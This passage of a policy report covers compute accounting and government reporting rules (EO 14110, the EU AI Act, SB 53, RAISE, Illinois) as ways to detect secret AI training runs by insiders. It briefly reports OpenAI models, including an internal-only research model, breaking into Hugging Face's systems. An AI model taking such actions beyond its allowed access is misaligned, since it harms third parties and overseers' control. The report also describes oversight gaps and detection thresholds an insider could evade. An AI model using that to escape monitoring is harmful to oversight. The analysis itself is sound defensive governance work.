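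METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Similar terms would make a public compute audit hard to read, since Anthropic regards compute figures as commercially sensitive. They would do less harm to an insider check, provided the board gets the report without redactions.

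Two of the safeguards that Reuters says were under discussion would cause more trouble. One would have a company's employees watch the evaluators, but if the chief executive were the suspect, those employees could tell the chief executive which jobs the auditors had opened. The other would bar an evaluator at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also prevent one auditor from comparing SpaceX's and Anthropic's records of the chips that Anthropic rents from SpaceX.

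Some critics doubt that an evaluator such as METR can be independent at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

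METR has contradicted Anthropic in print, which is some evidence that personal ties don't decide its conclusions. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but banks can't remove those supervisors. A chief executive with a secret project could end an evaluator's access and cite security or cost as the reason.

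To make the compute auditor less dependent on management, the board committee should hire it, set its fee for several years in advance and hold the sole right to dismiss it. An accounting firm with no other business at the developer could check invoices and capacity, and hire AI specialists to examine computing jobs. This would reduce reliance on a few evaluators who know everyone in the industry.

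The auditor should also have the right to publish a short statement in a fixed form, which no one at the company can edit. In it, the auditor would state whether it had full access, whether the unexplained remainder exceeded the agreed alarm level, and how many serious exceptions were still open. For the illustrative developer, the auditor would report full access, a remainder above the alarm level and two open exceptions, without revealing chip counts or project names. If the auditor missed a publication date, investors and employees would know to ask why.

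## Reporting to governments: what existing rules ask for

A chief executive can't cancel a legal duty to report to a government, as they may be able to do with a voluntary audit. The United States and the European Union have written several rules about large training runs and the internal use of frontier models. None of the main rules requires a developer to account for all the chips it uses, though a US order that lasted less than 15 months came fairly close.

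### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. The first was from companies developing, or planning to develop, "dual-use foundation models", which are broad, general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. The companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the models' weights, how they protected the training and the weights, and the results of safety tests. Until Commerce set its own conditions, this requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences.

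At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²³ operations takes about 70,000 chip-hours, or 0.0065% of the illustrative developer's capacity over 90 days. Comparing totals would not reveal a run this small, so the government would have had to rely on job logs or a whistleblower.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large cluster had to file the second kind of report, giving the cluster's location and total computing power. The order defined such a cluster as machines in one data centre with fast connections and a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second. It didn't specify which number format to use for calculating that peak. About 101,000 H100s reach it in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 66,000 in 8-bit arithmetic at the speed Denain and Wu give.

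The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent system that September. The proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), would have required companies to notify the department's Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. The proposal also dropped the condition that a cluster be in one data centre, so several buildings with a fast enough network between them could have counted as one cluster.

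The proposed reporting duty would have covered a secret training run above 10²⁶ operations, whether or not the company planned to release the model. Training included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The duty applied to individuals as well as companies, so an insider who organised such a run might have had to report it personally. In practice, the insider would have kept quiet, and the company's compliance staff would have filed an honest but incomplete notice. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to inspect company records and premises and take sworn testimony. But the proposal included no routine comparison of a company's training runs with its chips.

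President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Commerce doesn't appear to have finalised its reporting rule. In November 2024, the AI law database AGORA listed it as a proposal in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*.

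### The proposed rule for cloud companies

In January 2024, Commerce also proposed that US cloud companies and their foreign resellers identify their customers, which the Bureau of Industry and Security compared to "know your customer" checks in other industries. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, cloud companies would also have had to report a training run if they had "knowledge" that a foreign customer's transaction could result in a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider couldn't avoid the duty by not asking questions.

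This could have exposed an insider who rented chips through a foreign shell company. But the reporting duties concerned only foreign persons and resellers, according to a presidential notice in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*. They would not have applied to an executive who used five American shell companies.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. Part of the rule's legal basis remained after the rescission, because the rule also implemented an order from the last days of the first Trump administration.

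### The EU's threshold and how to count towards it

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. Rahman notes that the Act requires safety evaluations and adversarial testing for such models. The illustrative developer's unapproved job of 7 million chip-hours amounts to almost exactly 10²⁵ FLOP.

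The European Commission's guidelines explain how to estimate training compute from either the hardware used or the size of the model and its training data. *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, says developers should estimate a model's cumulative training compute before starting a large run and notify the Commission if the estimate reaches the threshold. Developers can argue that a model that reaches the threshold poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides.

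Early notice is valuable, but the figure describes only one model. Even if a developer notified the Commission of ten models, the Commission wouldn't know how many chips the developer had or what it was doing with the chips not used for those models.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, covers internal use in more detail. Delaney and colleagues point out that the Code's definition of "use" includes a developer's own use of its model. Signatories must tell the Commission's AI Office how they have used and expect to use each model, including to develop or oversee other models. They must also protect against insider threats.

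The Code also requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks, and to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). It doesn't require a compute account, which would show whether those people received the computing power. Outsiders were never able to establish this for OpenAI's Superalignment team.

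Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By the end of August, the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 developers.

### Models that never reach the EU market

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to a model that its developer never releases. The argument against applying it starts with the Act's definitions. Braun, Vallery and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*, write that the Act does not cover models used for research, development or prototyping before release. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that the Act defines a provider as someone who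 places a model on the market. A developer that keeps a model inside the company might therefore never take on duties such as testing and incident reporting for it.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings under which the Act would cover internal use, and the objections to them. One relies on the phrase "putting into service". A developer that gives its staff in the EU an AI system to use has arguably put it into service, even if no customer ever sees it. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* extends this to internal systems built on general-purpose models. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) also consider the Act's exception for scientific research narrow, because it covers only systems whose sole purpose is such research.

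The Commission's guidelines give the broader view some support. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market include using it in certain internal processes. But the compliance website SAIG summarises Recital 97 of the Act as excluding purely internal uses that have no consequences for third parties or people's rights.

This test would have a fair chance of covering a model that writes the code for a commercial product. A chief executive's private model supports no product, so the company could call its use purely internal. Using it to plan a coup would plainly affect people's rights, but by then it would be too late for the Commission to act.

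The broader view also leaves some training uncovered. Apollo Research reads Article 2(8) as exempting work done before any deployment, internal or external, including pre-training and post-training. On this reading, a secret training run would be exempt until someone put the model to use.

A recent incident may force the Commission to take a position. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI, an "internal-only research model" had the largest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes this and argues that companies can't assume such models are out of scope. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

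### State laws that name internal use

California's SB 53 avoids the European dispute because it explicitly covers internal use. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also report on that risk "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule".

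Developers write these reports, which are confidential summaries of risk. Kwon and Casper found no independent check on their accuracy. Developers must also review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law doesn't define that word. If the compliance staff don't know about a secret model, their summary will omit it without anyone lying. A chief executive who knew about the model and made a misleading statement about the risk could break the law, but the maximum penalty is $1 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that is less than 1% of the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

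The threshold may also be too high. 虎嗅网 notes that the law counts later training towards a model's total, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, even including post-training. An equally capable secret model could therefore fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model.

New York's RAISE Act has almost the same text on internal use and takes effect at the start of 2027. The version signed in December 2025 also requires developers to register. Kwon and Casper observe that registration helps the state find the developers but doesn't reveal what systems they run internally.

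Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definitions and thresholds as very close to those of the other two states. BillTrack50's *IL SB0315* lists internal use among the risks that developers must address. The main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

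The Illinois audit checks whether a developer complies with the law. If a developer promised compute accounts in its published framework, the auditor would have good reason to check whether it kept them. A developer that made no such promise could pass the audit without showing anyone how it used its chips.

All three states also require incident reports, but these are unlikely to reveal a secret workload. California gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, while the other two states give them 72 hours. Fischer and Presta write that no case of an AI agent breaking out of its test environment has clearly met the states' shared definition of an incident. An undisclosed training run that hasn't yet hurt anyone is even less likely to meet it. The EU has a similar problem. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI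 had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report future ones.

### Federal proposals since 2025

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would let federal regulators request a developer's code, data and model weights. Kwon and Casper see two weaknesses in the bill: enforcement applies only when a company releases a system externally, and regulators must already know which company to investigate.

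Executive Order 14409 (2026) expands voluntary oversight of frontier models but, according to the Congressional Research Service, does not require licensing or advance approval. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. The accord could lead to compute audits, but it is voluntary, so a company can leave it more easily than it can ignore a statute.

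### What a regulator could request now

Delaney and colleagues wrote their April 2026 guide to give developers one format for internal-use reports in California, New York and the EU. Under the guide, a developer reports on any internal system that is riskier than everything it has released, for example because it is more capable or has fewer safety features. This test has no compute threshold, so it would include a secret model of any size if the people writing the report knew about it. The developer reports every quarter and must send an update within 14 days if a change undermines its previous argument for safety.

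Several items in the guide would be useful to someone checking compute accounts. They include:

- how much compute went to experiments that AI models designed, compared with those that people designed
- how much the developer spent on running models for AI research
- what part AI systems played in allocating compute and approving training runs
- whether models can give themselves more access
- any security violations by staff, even if nobody proved malice
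- the results of security tests that simulate an insider.

The guide also asks developers to explain why they left out any item, because readers otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. A regulator could cite this provision when asking why a report on internal use gave no total for internal inference. But none of the listed items includes a comparison of a developer's computing capacity with its logged jobs, so a regulator could receive all of them and still miss an unlisted cluster.

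Delaney and colleagues recommend putting information about insider threats in a separate, confidential annex. Details of access rules, monitoring and staff vetting could help a malicious insider. Companies rarely publish the results of security tests for the same reason. Publishing details of compute accounts could also help an insider. If the illustrative developer announced that it reviews research jobs above 100,000 chip-hours and investigates remainders above 22 million chip-hours, an insider would know to stay below both thresholds.

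The internal audit team should write the part about compute and send it straight to the regulator and the board committee, so that no executive reads it first.

### What the rules count and what they leave out

The table compares the rules with the quantities that a compute accountant needs.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Total capacity | Jobs | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 reporting proposal | Rescinded; never finalised | Clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second | Training runs above 10²⁶ operations | Power to inspect, but no routine audit |
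| Cloud customer rule | Never finalised | No | Some foreign customers' training runs | Provider reports on customer |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force | No | Training compute of each large model; description of its uses | Commission can request information and evaluate models |
| California SB 53 | In force | No | Summary of risk from internal use | None on the summaries |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts in 2027 | No | Summary of risk from internal use | None on the summaries |
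| Illinois Act | Starts in 2027 | No | Framework must address internal use | Yearly audit from 2028 |

A duty to submit compute accounts would combine powers that governments have already used or written into law. They have required companies to report training runs and clusters, set out how to measure a model's training compute, and asked for confidential reports on internal use. Illinois has added an independent audit.

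The rules mostly count the compute behind a model, though, and a single model uses only part of a developer's fleet. Suppose all 254 million chip-hours that the illustrative developer used for its next public model went into one training run. At 40% utilisation, the run would take about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above every threshold in the table. But it would use only 23.5% of the quarter's capacity, and the reported training figure would not cover the other 826 million chip-hours.

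Under the rescinded order, the government would have learned more. If the illustrative developer's chips at cloud A formed one cluster and its chips at cloud B formed another, both clusters would have been large enough to report. Together they supply 66% of the developer's capacity. Its 50,000 owned chips would have been too few to report, and its 100,000 leased chips would have fallen just below the threshold. The order did not require anyone to explain what the chips in reported clusters were being used for.

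Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem: regulators need information to know what to investigate, but can get that information only through oversight. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time. Compute accounts partly solve the problem, because if 30 million chip-hours are missing, a regulator can ask why without knowing that a secret model exists.

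### Lines that a new rule would need

A legislature could fill most of this gap with a short addition to an existing law. The following draft is an illustration, not a quotation from any bill.

1. This section applies to any AI developer that can use more than 100,000 H100-equivalent chips, whether it owns, leases, rents or borrows them.
2. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, the developer shall report the chip-hours available to it, the chip-hours used by logged jobs, measured idle time and the remainder, for each type of chip. It shall divide the logged jobs into training, other research, internal inference and service to customers.
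3. The developer shall explain any remainder above 2% of capacity. It shall also list every job, or group of linked jobs, that used more than 5 million chip-hours and had no valid approval or produced a model missing from its register.
4. An independent auditor shall check the report against suppliers' records and power measurements, and send it directly to the regulator and a legislative committee that includes the opposition.
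5. The recipients shall keep the report confidential and use it only to find and investigate undisclosed workloads.

The first line is the most important change because it bases the duty on the size of the fleet. The duty would apply whether or not the developer ever released a model, so the European argument about unreleased models wouldn't arise. All five companies in Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 had far more than 100,000 H100-equivalents.

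The third line would require the illustrative developer to explain the 2.8% remainder and list the unapproved 7-million-chip-hour job. The developer would still have to rely on its own logs to detect small adjustments to a model and small-scale misuse of an existing one.

These lines would be easiest to add to California's SB 53, since developers there already send the state a regular report. A quarterly report could come too late to stop a secret run, so its main use would be to ensure that the developer keeps its own weekly accounts. An auditor could later compare these with the quarterly total.

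### Objections

Developers will say that the accounts contain trade secrets, and even the totals do. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The draft reduces the risk by leaving code, datasets and job logs with the developer, where the auditor can read them. The regulator would hold only totals and exceptions, which would still be worth stealing but far less valuable than the logs.

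A government might also misuse the figures, since such data can serve more than one purpose. Commerce's 2024 proposal presented the reports partly as a way to make sure that models were safe and reliable, but also to help decide whether the government should stimulate AI development and make models available to the defence industry. A president could use the same figures to pressure a company, or an official could be working with the insider whom the accounting is meant to detect.

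Confidentiality rules give limited protection against this. The Defense Production Act forbids officials from publishing what companies submit, but the president can lift the restriction by finding that secrecy would harm national defence. That exception would be a serious weakness if the president were planning to seize power. Sending the same report to legislators from more than one party, as Davidson and colleagues propose, makes it harder for the executive branch to suppress or distort, but it also means more people could leak it. The added risk of leaks seems worth accepting for this purpose, provided that the report contains only totals.

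The last objection is that regulators wouldn't understand the reports they received. Delaney and colleagues concede that reporting is only as valuable as the regulator's ability to assess it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that California needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI. This possible lack of expertise is a good reason to send a government only a one-page account that an auditor has already checked.

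The number of reports would also be small. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds in 2024, and that new respondents would together spend about 5,000 hours a year answering its survey. With 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's time. Auditing a whole fleet would take considerably more work, but a regulator with a few people who understood clusters could read 15 short reports a quarter and spend most of its time on the ones with a large remainder.
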